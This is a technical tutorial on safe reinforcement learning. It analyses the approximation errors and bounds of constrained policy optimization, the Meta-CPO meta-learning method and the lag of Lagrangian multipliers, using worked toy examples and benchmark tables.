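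With $\delta=0.01$, the trust region stops the first step at $x=0.47$, where the cost is 0.151. On the second step, the linearized cost constraint is tighter than the trust region. With a single parameter, no direction raises reward without raising cost, so the step stops where the linearized cost reaches the limit. The policy moves by 0.38 and ends with a cost of 0.207.

| | Change in $\theta$ | Predicted cost | Actual cost |
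|---|---|---|---|
| One step, no trust region | 1.11 | 0.200 | 0.252 |
| First step, $\delta=0.01$ | 0.47 | 0.142 | 0.151 |
| Second step, $\delta=0.01$ | 0.38 | 0.200 | 0.207 |

The trust region reduces the overshoot from 0.052 to 0.007 but does not eliminate it. Wherever the cost curve bends upwards, a step predicted to land exactly on the limit ends above it.

A small region also slows adaptation in task A, where going fast has a cost of only 0.25 and the best safe policy has $p=0.8$. With $\delta=0.01$, a policy that starts at $p=0.2$ reaches $p=0.54$ after five steps, the number Cho and Sun use, and needs nine to come within 0.01 of the optimum. Meta-training can help by finding a better starting policy, but in this example a higher starting $p$ would break task B's limit.

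### What the line search repairs

CPO checks the proposed step with a backtracking line search, which evaluates the surrogate cost and the KL divergence at the proposed policy without the linear and quadratic approximations. If either constraint fails, the search shortens the step and checks again.

In the fast/slow example, the line search removes the overshoot if the program knows the true values. Each episode contains only one decision, so the new policy cannot change which states it visits, and the surrogate equals the true cost. The line search would reject the step to a cost of 0.207, and shortening that step by a fifth gives a cost of 0.195, which is within the limit. It would also detect that the first step has a true KL divergence of 0.013, not the 0.01 that the quadratic approximation predicted.

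Shortening a step moves the proposed policy back towards the current one. That restores safety if the current policy is safe, but if it is already over the limit, a shorter step usually reduces cost by less. The line search also cannot correct the surrogate's error in longer episodes, such as the extra visits to the wet corridor, because it evaluates the same surrogate.

Sampling error is the larger obstacle. The line search checks estimates from the same episodes that produced the proposal. At $p=0.151$, the program has about a 40% chance of going fast in at most two of 20 episodes. If it goes fast in two, its measured cost is 0.10, and it estimates the cost of the proposed policy, $p=0.207$, to be about 0.14. The line search then accepts that policy unchanged.

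Achiam and colleagues had far more data, with 50,000 or 100,000 time steps per update. In their shortest task, with 15-step episodes, each update used more than 3,000 episodes. Even so, in the ant and humanoid tasks, one setting of the advantage estimator substantially overestimated the cost gradient, and the algorithm took unsafe steps. Overestimation is dangerous when the policy is above the cost limit, because it makes a small correction look sufficient.

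To offset approximation errors in the true cost, "Constrained Policy Optimization" (CPO) recommends a safety margin. In most of its experiments, the constrained cost included an extra term, a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. This term almost completely made up for the errors, and CPO came close to satisfying the limit even without it.

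One could also build the margin into the update. In *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025) observe that CPO's practical version may break the constraint during training, and they add a quadratic term to the linearized cost constraint. If this term is at least as large as the error due to curvature, the constraint never underestimates cost, so a step from a safe policy ends at a safe policy. In task B, adding $0.05x^2$ is enough. Even without a trust region, the first step from $p=0.1$ then ends at 0.194 instead of 0.252. Mestres and colleagues prove that with estimated values and gradients, each update is safe with a chosen probability, provided the program collects enough episodes. They test the method on only one navigation example.

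### The worst-case cost after an update

CPO's theoretical guarantee limits the effect of the change in visited states. Achiam and colleagues first show that the absolute difference between the two policies' state distributions, summed over all states, is at most $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the average total variation distance between their action probabilities (half the sum of the absolute differences). The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears because one different action can lead to different states for the rest of the episode.

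The error in the surrogate is at most this gap multiplied by the largest cost advantage that the new policy can encounter,

$$\epsilon_C=\max_s\Big|\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'}\big[A_C(s,a)\big]\Big|,$$

and by a second factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, because costs accumulate over time. Pinsker's inequality converts the KL limit into a limit on total variation distance, which is at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$ on average. Since the surrogate cost is at most $d$, the result is

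$$J_C(\pi')\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The proof assumes that the new policy satisfies both the surrogate cost limit and the KL limit, and that the current cost and the advantages are known exactly. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* points out that the bound leaves out estimation error. The bound also leaves out linearization error, as task B shows. With one decision per episode, $\gamma$ can be set to 0 and the bound allows no excess, yet the second step reached 0.207. That step solved the linearized problem but broke the surrogate limit, so the theorem does not apply to it.

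In long episodes, the allowance above $d$ is enormous. Take $\delta=0.01$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon_C=1$:

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.02}\times0.99\times1}{0.01^2}\approx1{,}400.$$

If no step costs more than 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the total discounted cost of an episode cannot exceed $1/(1-0.99)=100$. A guarantee that allows a cost of 100 or more therefore holds for every policy, including the most dangerous one. Achiam and colleagues used $\delta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.995$ in all their experiments, with cost limits between 0.1 and 10. For $\epsilon_C=1$, these settings allow the cost to exceed the limit by about 5,600.

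Reducing the allowance from 1,400 to 1 by changing only the trust region would require a $\delta$ of about $5\times10^{-9}$, roughly two million times smaller. With steps that small, task A would need nearly 13,000 updates instead of nine, which defeats the purpose of fast adaptation. Achiam and colleagues derive an update that penalizes each policy for its distance from the last one, and it provably stays within the limit at every step if it starts there. They set it aside because its steps could be too small when the discount factor is close to 1.

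The bound still shows what makes an update risky. The allowance grows with the square of the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, so moving $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.995 quadruples the allowance but only doubles the largest possible cost. The allowance is also proportional to the square root of the trust-region size $\delta$, so reducing it tenfold requires making $\delta$ a hundred times smaller. The bound does not depend on the number of parameters, so a larger network does not weaken the guarantee.

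Setting $\epsilon_C$ to 1 is also pessimistic. A policy's own advantages average to zero in every state, so $\epsilon_C$ is small if the new policy stays close to the old one everywhere. It is only 0.05 in the first step in task B. A limit on the average KL divergence does not ensure that the policies are close everywhere, because the new policy may change greatly in a few rarely visited states. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\epsilon_C=0.1$, the allowance is about 1.3 and the largest possible cost is 10, so the bound is a meaningful restriction.

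For an inner loop, the bound's most important property is that it starts from $d$ rather than from the previous policy's cost. Each update uses a new cost measurement and the same limit $d$, so the worst-case excesses do not add up over successive steps. As long as each update meets its surrogate limit, the same form of bound applies to every adapted policy, in each task separately. It does not apply to the starting policy, which has not yet been updated for the task.

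### How CPO performs in benchmarks

Over long episodes the bound permits almost any cost, so only experiments can show how well CPO controls it. Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on simulated robots that ran in a circle while staying inside a narrow safe area, or collected apples while avoiding bombs. They compared it with a Lagrangian method that used the same trust-region updates. CPO drove cost almost directly to the limit and held it there, very precisely in the two simplest tasks, while the Lagrangian method often overcorrected or undercorrected. Most of the plots of these results show the cost with the safety margin included.

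The ranking did not hold in a broader test. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Safety Gym, a suite of 18 robot-control environments whose obstacles and goals change position at the start of each episode. They reported, with some surprise, that CPO performed poorly there compared with Lagrangian methods. Achiam was also CPO's lead author, so a rival's careless implementation is an unlikely explanation.

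Later comparisons mostly use the successor suite, *Safety-Gymnasium*. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) extended the robots and tasks and analysed 16 algorithms across 54 environments. They trace CPO's occasional bad updates to its Taylor approximations and to inverting the large matrix $H$, which is consistent with the linearization error in task B.

In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) propose a Lagrangian method and compare it with eleven others on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25. They used the OmniSafe software library for the existing methods. Results for seven of the tasks appear below. PPO-Lagrangian combines a multiplier on cost with proximal policy optimization, which restrains each update by clipping changes in action probabilities instead of solving a trust-region problem. The values are averages over the last 100 rounds of training, excluding extreme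 values, with 95% confidence intervals for cost from five random seeds.

| Task | CPO reward | CPO cost | PPO-Lagrangian reward | PPO-Lagrangian cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,056 | 19.6 ± 1.1 | 3,134 | 24.3 ± 1.7 |
| Humanoid | 6,213 | 18.3 ± 2.9 | 6,415 | 25.5 ± 0.7 |
| Hopper | 1,639 | 28.1 ± 3.5 | 607 | 22.6 ± 7.1 |
| CarButton | 0.85 | 33.3 ± 2.8 | 0.52 | 25.8 ± 2.2 |
| CarGoal | 26.7 | 27.4 ± 0.6 | 27.7 | 26.8 ± 2.0 |
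| PointButton | 7.0 | 25.0 ± 0.4 | 9.1 | 24.1 ± 4.7 |
| PointGoal | 22.6 | 26.9 ± 0.6 | 21.8 | 22.0 ± 1.6 |

The first three tasks reward a robot for moving forward and penalize excessive speed. In the other four, a car or a point-shaped robot must reach goals or press buttons without entering dangerous areas. CPO's average cost exceeds the limit in four of the seven tasks, and in three of those (CarButton, CarGoal and PointGoal) the whole confidence interval is above the limit. The largest excess is in CarButton, where the average cost is a third over the limit. PPO-Lagrangian exceeds the limit in three tasks, but by 7% at most, and each interval includes the limit of 25.

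CPO errs in different directions on different tasks. In Ant and Humanoid, it leaves more than a fifth of the permitted cost unused and earns slightly less reward than PPO-Lagrangian. In Hopper, it earns far more reward, but at a higher cost. These results come from only five seeds, and researchers introducing a competing method have little incentive to tune CPO. The excess costs nonetheless agree with *SteinGate* (2026), which reports that standard CPO kept cost close to or above the limit on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with frequent violations during training.

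Lagrangian methods do not reliably keep a policy within its cost limit. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) describes them as oscillating around the limit because their multipliers react late, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a policy may break its constraints while the multiplier is still adjusting. CPO also performs well on some problems. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a benchmark of planning and scheduling problems from operations research, places it among the most stable methods. The strongest method overall in that benchmark is a hybrid that combines trust-region updates with a Lagrange multiplier.

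All of these experiments train one policy over many updates, and the table above covers only the final part of training. An inner loop takes only a few steps, so it has no comparable final part in which early errors can average out. Where the layout changes between episodes, the benchmark limit of 25 applies only to the average cost over layouts.

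## Differentiating through a constrained step: Meta-CPO

An inner loop has time for only a few CPO updates, so its result depends heavily on where it starts. Cho and Sun train the starting policy with a method called Meta-CPO, which uses CPO updates in both loops. Each round of meta-training goes as follows:

1. Draw five tasks and give each a copy of the starting parameters $\theta$.
2. In each task, run the current policy, estimate the reward gradient, the cost gradient and the excess over the limit, and take a CPO step. Do this five times.
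3. Estimate the reward and cost of the five adapted policies.
4. Calculate how a small change in $\theta$ would have changed those rewards and costs.
5. Use these derivatives in one more CPO step, which updates $\theta$ itself.

On a new task, the program performs only the second item. The fourth is the difficult one because each CPO step is the solution of an optimization problem, and the program must differentiate that solution.

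### Why MAML's Jacobian no longer applies

In MAML, the inner step is a fixed multiple of the reward gradient, so the adapted parameters depend on $\theta$ through that gradient alone. A CPO step $x$ depends on three quantities: the reward gradient $g$, the cost gradient $b$, and the excess over the limit, $u$. All three change with $\theta$. The Jacobian of one step is therefore

$$\frac{d\phi}{d\theta}=I+\frac{\partial x}{\partial g}\nabla^2J_R+\frac{\partial x}{\partial b}\nabla^2J_C+\frac{\partial x}{\partial u}\,b^\top.$$

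Setting $x=\alpha g$ makes the last two terms vanish and recovers MAML's $I+\alpha\nabla^2J_R$. The general case also requires the Hessian of the cost, which must be estimated from sampled episodes too, and the three partial derivatives of $x$. No single explicit formula for $x$ holds everywhere, because its form depends on which constraints limit the step.

*OptNet* (Amos and Kolter, 2017) differentiates the conditions that characterize the solution, which works whichever algorithm found it. An alternative is unrolling, which means recording every operation of the numerical solver and differentiating through the whole sequence. Amos and Kolter point out that unrolling is awkward with constraints, since the solver often projects its intermediate results onto the permitted set, and these projections can be hard to unroll.

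### Differentiating the optimality conditions

The conditions in question are the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which every solution of a well-behaved convex problem satisfies. For a CPO step with Euclidean distance in place of KL divergence, as in Cho and Sun's implementation, they are

$$g=\lambda x+\nu b,\qquad \lambda\big(\tfrac12x^\top x-\delta\big)=0,\qquad \nu\,(u+b^\top x)=0,$$

together with the two constraints themselves and the requirement that neither multiplier be negative. The first condition states that the reward gradient is a weighted sum of the two constraints' gradients, so no permitted change of direction gains reward. The other two state that a constraint has a positive multiplier only if the step reaches its boundary.

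Now suppose that $\theta$ changes slightly, which changes $g$, $b$ and $u$ by $dg$, $db$ and $du$. The new step must satisfy the same conditions. If both constraints bind, differentiating the conditions gives a system of linear equations for the change in the step, $dx$, and in the multipliers:

$$\begin{bmatrix}\lambda I & x & b\\ x^\top & 0 & 0\\ b^\top & 0 & 0\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}dx\\ d\lambda\\ d\nu\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}dg-\nu\,db\\ 0\\ -du-x^\top db\end{bmatrix}.$$

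The middle row keeps the length of the step fixed, so only its direction can change. The bottom row keeps the predicted cost at the limit. Solving the system gives the derivative of the step without solving the original problem again.

A change in the reward gradient alone leaves the bottom two entries on the right at zero, so it can move the step only in directions perpendicular to both $x$ and $b$. Veviurko, Boehmer and de Weerdt (2023), in *You Shall Pass*, prove more generally that a solution does not respond to changes in the objective along directions that its binding constraints block. If the outer gradient lies entirely in those directions, it vanishes and training stalls, even far from the optimum. Their theorem assumes a fixed permitted set, but in Meta-CPO the set also moves with $\theta$, which gives the outer loop a signal through $b$ and $u$.

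Cho and Sun solve these equations with software layers from *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers* (Agrawal, Amos and colleagues, 2019), which embed convex problems in neural networks. The software translates the problem into a standard form called a cone program, solves it, and translates the solution back. Both translations are affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus a constant), so they are easy to differentiate. The software differentiates the solving step with the same implicit method.

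The derivative exists only under certain conditions. Amos and Kolter prove that it exists almost everywhere for quadratic programs with a strictly convex objective and linear constraints. CPO's subproblem has a linear objective and a quadratic constraint, so their theorem does not cover it. *Differentiating Through a Quadratic Cone Program* (Healey, Nobel and Boyd, 2025) gives conditions for a broader class of problems that includes CPO's. The solution must be unique, a projection used to describe it must be differentiable at that point, and the matrix of the resulting linear system must be invertible. When the matrix is not invertible, Agrawal and colleagues' software returns a least-squares answer, which is not a true derivative but can still be used for training.

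### One parameter, and a jump at the limit

In task B of the fast/slow example, the expected cost equals $p$ and the limit is 0.2. With $\delta=0.125$, a step can change the example's single parameter, $\theta$, by at most 0.5.

Far below the limit, the trust region stops the step. The step is then always 0.5, and raising the starting $\theta$ by a small amount raises the adapted $\theta$ by the same amount, so the derivative is 1. Closer to the limit, the cost constraint stops the step first:

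$$x=-\frac ub=\frac{0.2-p}{p(1-p)}.$$

The reward gradient has dropped out. Doubling the reward for going fast would change nothing, because the remaining room and the cost gradient determine the step completely. Differentiating gives

$$\frac{d\phi}{d\theta}=1+\frac{dx}{d\theta}=1-1+\frac{u}{b^2}\frac{db}{d\theta}=\frac{(p-0.2)(1-2p)}{p(1-p)}.$$

The $-1$ appears because a higher starting point leaves less room under the cost limit, which shortens the step by the same amount to first order. The higher start and the shorter step cancel, so only the term from the cost's curvature remains.

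| Starting $p$ | What stops the step | Change in $\theta$ | Adapted $p$ | Derivative $d\phi/d\theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Trust region | 0.50 | 0.155 | 1 |
| 0.13 | Trust region | 0.50 | 0.198 | 1 |
| 0.15 | Cost limit | 0.39 | 0.207 | −0.27 |
| 0.18 | Cost limit | 0.14 | 0.201 | −0.09 |
| 0.25 | Cost limit | −0.27 | 0.203 | 0.13 |
| 0.35 | Trust region (recovery step) | −0.50 | 0.246 | 1 |

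The derivative jumps from 1 to −0.36 at a starting $p\approx0.14$, where the binding constraint changes. The adapted policy still changes continuously, but it has a kink where the adapted $p$ stops rising with the starting $p$, at about 0.211, and begins to fall back towards 0.2. The derivative jumps again, from 0.19 to 1, at a starting $p\approx0.31$, where a single step can no longer reach the cost limit and CPO switches to its recovery step.

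At the first kink, the middle and bottom rows of the linear system place incompatible conditions on the single number $dx$, so the matrix is not invertible. The program will almost never land exactly on that point, but it can step across it, and a derivative computed on one side is wrong on the other. For example, the derivative at $p=0.13$ predicts that a higher start will give a higher adapted $p$, but an outer step to 0.18 crosses the kink, and most of the predicted gain does not occur.

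The example also shows why the first-order shortcut is riskier here than in MAML. At a starting value of $p=0.15$, replacing the Jacobian with 1 gives a positive derivative of the adapted policy's cost with respect to the starting value, but the true derivative is negative. In ordinary MAML, the same shortcut gave an outer gradient that was about a third too small but had the right sign.

### Five steps and the outer update

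Over $K$ inner steps, the chain rule multiplies one Jacobian per step. If $A_{i,k}$ is the Jacobian of step $k$ in task $i$, the outer gradient for reward is

$$\frac{dF}{d\theta}=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}A_{i,0}^\top A_{i,1}^\top\cdots A_{i,K-1}^\top\;g_i(\phi_i^K),$$

where $M$ is the number of tasks and $g_i(\phi_i^K)$ is the reward gradient at the final policy. The program can work backwards from that gradient and solve one linear system per step, so it never has to write out a Jacobian. The outer gradient for cost, $dG/d\theta$, has the same form with the cost gradient at the end. Amos and Kolter show that the backward calculation costs little once the solver has factorized the matrix for the original problem, since the two calculations can share most of the work.

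The outer update then solves

$$\max_{y}\;\Big(\frac{dF}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}y\quad\text{subject to}\quad \bar u+\Big(\frac{dG}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}y\le0,\qquad \tfrac12\,y^\top H y\le\delta_\theta,$$

where $y$ is the change in $\theta$, $\bar u$ is the current excess over the limit averaged over the sampled tasks, and $\delta_\theta$ is the size of the outer trust region. If no step satisfies both constraints, the update only reduces cost, as in ordinary CPO.

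Near the cost limit, the product of the Jacobians can shrink almost to zero, which means the starting point has almost no influence on the final policy. For a start at $p=0.1$ in task B, the derivatives of the first three steps are 1, −0.24 and 0.02. Their product is about −0.005, and by then the policy is at the limit. This insensitivity to the starting point is good for the final policy, but it also means that a start at $p=0.25$, which breaks B's limit, gives practically the same final policy as a start at $p=0.18$, which respects it. The outer loop therefore does not favor the safe start.

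Adding task A makes the outer update move the starting policy in the wrong direction. In A, where the best safe policy has $p=0.8$, five steps from $p=0.2$ reach only $p=0.75$, so a higher start would help. In B, the policy is already at the limit and stays there. The average cost after adaptation is 0.194, slightly below the outer limit of 0.2. With an outer trust region of the same size, one outer CPO update raises the starting policy from $p=0.2$ to about 0.244. The average cost after adaptation is still below 0.2, so the update satisfies its constraint. But the starting policy now has a cost of 0.244 in task B, 22% over the limit, and it must run there before adaptation can correct it.

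This calculation uses exact values, so more data would not change the outcome. It is an example of the objection Ni and Kamgarpour raise about safety during exploration. With many parameters, the loss of influence mainly affects the direction across the cost boundary, and the outer loop can still learn which way to move along the boundary.

Averaging over a small sample of tasks is also a weakness, because the sample may miss the dangerous ones. If one task in ten is dangerous, a batch of five contains no dangerous task 59% of the time. Outer updates from those batches can use up room under the cost limit that the dangerous tasks needed.

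### The claim of guaranteed improvement

Cho and Sun write in their abstract that their analysis demonstrates "guaranteed monotonic improvement", meaning that no outer update makes the starting policy worse. They start with an inequality from trust-region methods, in which the gain in true reward from an update is at least the gain in surrogate reward minus a penalty that grows with the KL divergence. They average this over the tasks to get a lower bound on how much the adapted policies improve at each inner step.

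Cho and Sun then argue that, if the inner updates stay within the outer trust region, the next starting policy performs at least as well as the adapted policies do on average:

$$J(\theta_{n+1})\ge\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^MJ_i(\phi_i^{k+1}).$$

If every inner step raises average reward, the starting policy must then improve too. They apply the same reasoning to cost.

However, inner steps do not always raise reward, because correcting a constraint violation can require lowering reward. In task B, for example, a recovery step from $p=0.35$ lowers $p$ to 0.246, which also lowers reward.

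The inequality itself is harder to accept, because it compares one policy that must serve every task with several that have each specialized in one. In the left/right example, where going left is costly in task L and going right in task R, suppose the starting policy chooses each direction with probability 0.1, so that its cost is exactly at a limit of 0.1 in both tasks. An inner step can raise the probability of going right to 0.15 in L, or of going left to 0.15 in R, at no extra cost. The adapted policies then earn 0.25 each at a cost of 0.1. Any single policy that earns 0.25 must move in a quarter of its episodes, so its average cost over the two tasks is 0.125. No starting policy can therefore match the adapted ones on both reward and cost, however small the inner step is. The outer objective does not require such a match, since it rewards performance after adaptation.

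The condition on the outer trust region is also demanding. Each inner step can cover a distance of $\sqrt{2\delta}$, so five steps in the same direction can cover $5\sqrt{2\delta}$. To contain them, $\delta_\theta$ must be 25 times as large as $\delta$, because $\delta$ grows with the square of distance. The outer update can then move much farther from the point where its linear approximations are accurate.

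#### Euclidean distance in place of KL divergence

In their implementation, Cho and Sun also depart from the theory by replacing the KL matrix $H$ with the identity, because the software cannot use the matrix-vector shortcuts that let CPO avoid writing out $H$. The trust region then limits the change in the parameters instead of the change in the policy's action probabilities.

In the fast/slow example, a step of 0.5 in $\theta$ from $p=0.5$ changes the policy, as measured by KL divergence, almost 18 times as much as the same step from $p=0.01$. A Euclidean trust region measures both steps as the same size. In a neural network, the effect of a parameter change on the actions also varies from one layer to another.

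Cho and Sun acknowledge that the replacement can compromise the guarantee. To make up for it, they take several inner steps, on the assumption that these lead to a better policy. Each extra step begins with a new measurement of cost, so it can correct the previous step's error. But the extra steps do not limit the KL divergence of any step, and both the improvement inequality and CPO's bound on cost rely on that limit. The backtracking line search could restore a KL limit by shortening steps that change the policy too much, but it would not fix the comparison between one starting policy and several adapted ones.

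### The cost of differentiating through a solver

Cho and Sun say the main practical limitation of their method is the number of parameters. Their policy networks have two hidden layers of 32 and 16 units, which gives roughly 1,500 to 2,500 parameters for observations of 28 to 60 numbers and actions of two. They report that layers of 64 and 32 units are also feasible but require more computation. They expect unstable performance in high-dimensional tasks and under external disturbances.

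Solving and differentiating a dense problem takes time proportional to the cube of its size. In 2017, Amos and Kolter considered their solver practical up to about 1,000 dimensions. Going from layers of 32 and 16 to layers of 64 and 32 would increase the largest of these networks from about 2,500 parameters to 6,000. By the cubic rule, each step would then take about 14 times as long. Meta-CPO solves 25 such problems in every round, one for each of five steps in each of five tasks.

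Better software has since eased part of this burden. Cho and Sun used the CVXPYlayers library, which previously computed derivatives only on the central processor, so a program training its network on a graphics processor had to copy data back and forth at every step. According to the CVXPY project, which develops the library, version 1.0 can keep the data on the graphics processor. Healey and colleagues tested a similar change on a problem with about 3,000 variables, and it cut the time per iteration from 97 seconds to 44. At 44 seconds each, 25 problems would take 18 minutes, though a CPO step should be faster because its structure is simpler than the test problem's.

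With a single cost limit, the solver is arguably unnecessary because CPO's step has a closed form in each of its regimes, which a program can differentiate directly. With Euclidean distance, these formulas contain only inner products of the two gradients, so the backward calculation needs Hessian-vector products but no full Hessians. A general solver is more useful with several cost limits, because the number of possible combinations of binding constraints grows quickly. Xu and Zhu use an inner update with a closed form and a meta-training method that needs no Hessians, and they report up to 70% faster training.

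### Experiments with simulated robots

Cho and Sun built their tasks in three environments based on the Safety Gym suite. In Point-Circle, a point-shaped robot runs in a circle and must stay between walls. Car-Circle-Hazard replaces the point-shaped robot with a car and adds hazards. In Point-Button, a point-shaped robot has to touch buttons.

They drew each task's layout at random from fixed ranges and used different ranges for testing:

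| Environment | Parameter | Meta-training | Meta-testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Circle | Circle radius | 1.0–1.5 | 2.0–2.5 |
| Point-Circle | Wall distance, relative to radius | 0.65–0.75 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Car-Circle-Hazard | Circle radius | 0.7–1.0 | 1.2–1.5 |
| Car-Circle-Hazard | Number of hazards | 3–7 | 7–12 |
| Point-Button | Number of buttons, and of hazards | 3–6 each | 6–10 each |
| Point-Button | Range in which objects appear | 1.75–2.0 | 2.5–3.0 |

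Apart from shared endpoints, the test ranges lie entirely outside the training ranges. This test is harder than the safety guarantee covers, because Cho and Sun restrict the guarantee on a project page to unseen tasks from the training distribution. Good results here are therefore evidence of generalization in practice, but the theory does not predict them.

The increase in difficulty from training to test depends on the environment. In Point-Circle, the walls are closer relative to the circle, so the robot must give up more of its ideal path. In Point-Button, the average number of objects rises by nearly 80%, but the area where they appear roughly doubles, so the arena is no more crowded than in training.

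In Car-Circle-Hazard, Cho and Sun also lowered the cost limit from 10 in training to 5 in testing. Meta-CPO is well suited to such a change because the limit enters every inner step through the excess $u$. A policy with a cost of 8 has $u=-2$ under the old limit and $u=3$ under the new one, so the next CPO step shifts to reducing cost. A method whose trained parameters encode the old limit would first have to unlearn it.

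Cho and Sun compared Meta-CPO with CPO without meta-learning, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which ignores cost, and Meta-TRPO, the meta-learning version of TRPO. Meta-CPO adapted to the unseen tasks with its average cost below the limit, including the tighter limit of 5. CPO was markedly unstable in testing. Cho and Sun conclude that the other three methods either were unstable or failed to meet the limits, and that the meta-learning methods did better in training and testing than the versions without meta-learning.

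In the project's code repository, *Meta-Constrained Policy Optimization (Meta-CPO) for Safe and Fast Adaptation for Nonstationary Domains*, Cho and Sun train the policy in randomized environments but evaluate its training performance in one fixed environment. A training curve below the cost limit therefore shows that the policy is safe in that environment, but gives little evidence about the other layouts it trained on.

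Each curve is the mean of three random seeds, with error bars of one standard error. For three normally distributed results, such a bar contains the true mean only about 58% of the time, and a 95% interval is more than four times as wide. If Meta-CPO had an average cost of 8 with a standard error of 1, for example, the 95% interval would run from 3.7 to 12.3, which extends above a limit of 10. A curve slightly below the limit therefore does not show that the method meets it.

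Three seeds are even less informative about rare failures. If one training run in five produced an unsafe starting policy, all three runs would still produce safe ones about half the time.

The four methods cover every combination of with and without meta-learning and with and without a cost limit, so comparing them can separate the effects of the two. The comparison does not show how much the differentiation itself contributes, because none of the four uses constrained inner steps with the first-order shortcut. That shortcut gets a sign wrong in the one-parameter example, but a network with 2,000 parameters has many directions in which the Jacobian may be close to the identity. A first-order Meta-CPO would need no differentiable solver and could use KL divergence and larger networks. Without testing that version, it is hard to say whether the differentiation, which is the most computationally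 demanding part of the method, improves results enough to justify the extra computation.

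## Lagrange multipliers in the inner loop

Meta-CPO solves a small constrained problem at every inner step and then has to differentiate the solution. A Lagrangian method needs no solver because it subtracts the cost, multiplied by an adjustable weight called the Lagrange multiplier, from the reward. Each policy step is then an ordinary gradient step on the difference. But the method must find the right weight in the same few steps it uses to adapt the policy, and the starting weight is usually wrong for a new task.

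### A price on cost

For a task with cost limit $d$, the Lagrangian is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,\nu)=J_R(\theta)-\nu\,\big(J_C(\theta)-d\big),\qquad \nu\ge 0.$$

The multiplier $\nu$ has the same role as in CPO's step. A Lagrangian method alternates between a policy step and a multiplier step:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\big(\nabla J_R(\theta)-\nu\nabla J_C(\theta)\big),\qquad \nu\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\nu+\kappa\,(\hat J_C-d)\big).$$

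Here $\alpha$ and $\kappa$ are step sizes, and $\hat J_C$ is the average cost measured in the latest batch of episodes. The multiplier rises when this cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. It cannot go below zero, since a negative multiplier would reward the policy for incurring cost.

The right multiplier depends on the task, because it equals the reward gained per unit of extra permitted cost. In task A of the fast/slow example, going fast costs 0.25, so raising the limit by 0.01 would let $p$ rise by 0.04, a gain of 4 units of reward per unit of cost. In task B, where going fast costs 1, the gain is only 1. At the balancing multiplier, $\nu=4$ in A and $\nu=1$ in B, the reward and cost gradients cancel and the policy stays where it is. If the multiplier is lower than this, $p$ rises, and if it is higher, $p$ falls. CPO's formula gives the same two values as soon as the policy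 reaches the limit.

A fixed penalty keeps $\nu$ at a value chosen in advance. In task B, no fixed value leads to the best safe policy from every starting point. If $\nu$ is below 1, the policy drifts towards always going fast, and if it is above 1, towards never doing so. The example is extreme because reward and cost are both proportional to $p$, but fixed penalties are also hard to tune in richer tasks. *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues, 2024) trained a simulated car with fixed multipliers of 1 and 5. The better learning rate was 0.0006 with a multiplier of 1 and 0.0003 with a multiplier of 5. With a multiplier of 1 and the lower rate, the policy broke its cost limit.

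With a learned multiplier, the user sets the cost limit and the algorithm learns how heavily to penalize cost. This is usually the more natural choice, because it is easier to say how much damage is acceptable than how much reward a unit of damage is worth. However, the algorithm learns the penalty from how far the policy exceeds the limit.

### How the multiplier lags behind cost

Suppose a policy starts in task B at $p=0.1$, where its cost is 0.1 and the limit is 0.2. The multiplier starts at 0, and policy steps have size 5. After each batch of episodes, the program takes a policy step and then updates the multiplier from the cost of that batch. The table assumes exact measurements and compares two step sizes for the multiplier. Each row gives the multiplier for the next policy step.

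| Policy steps taken | Cost, $\kappa=1$ | Multiplier, $\kappa=1$ | Cost, $\kappa=10$ | Multiplier, $\kappa=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.13 | 7.2 |
| 6 | 0.86 | 1.5 | 0.005 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 3.2 | 0.004 | 0 |

The first four costs do not depend on $\kappa$. The first two batches are within the limit, so the multiplier stays at zero. The third has a cost of 0.25, but the program takes another unpenalized step before it records the excess, and the cost reaches 0.45.

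With $\kappa=1$, cost keeps rising until the multiplier passes 1. An inner loop of five steps would return a policy with a cost of 0.84, more than four times the limit. The policy gets back below the limit only after ten steps. By then the multiplier is above 3, so it keeps pushing $p$ down even when the cost is well below the limit.

With $\kappa=10$, the policy is safe after five steps, so a guarantee about the final policy would hold. But before that, the program runs three policies with costs of 0.25, 0.45 and 0.62. The multiplier then overshoots to 7.2, and the policy almost never goes fast. Because the gradient is tiny when $p$ is this low, returning to $p=0.1$ takes more than 50 further steps.

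A trust region slows this overshoot but does not remove the lag. With $\delta=0.01$ and $\kappa=1$, the cost is 0.41 after five steps and peaks at 0.62 after eight. The policy moves to the upper edge of the trust region at every step until the multiplier exceeds 1, then turns back. CPO starts from the same policy with the same trust region but includes the cost limit in each step, and exceeds the limit by only 0.007 after its second step.

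### Convergence in the limit and the first few steps

Researchers have proved that, under certain assumptions, some Lagrangian methods converge to the best safe policy after many updates. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the proofs rely on the multiplier changing more slowly than the policy. A slower multiplier delays the penalty, so the policy may break the cost limit for many iterations before the penalty takes full effect.

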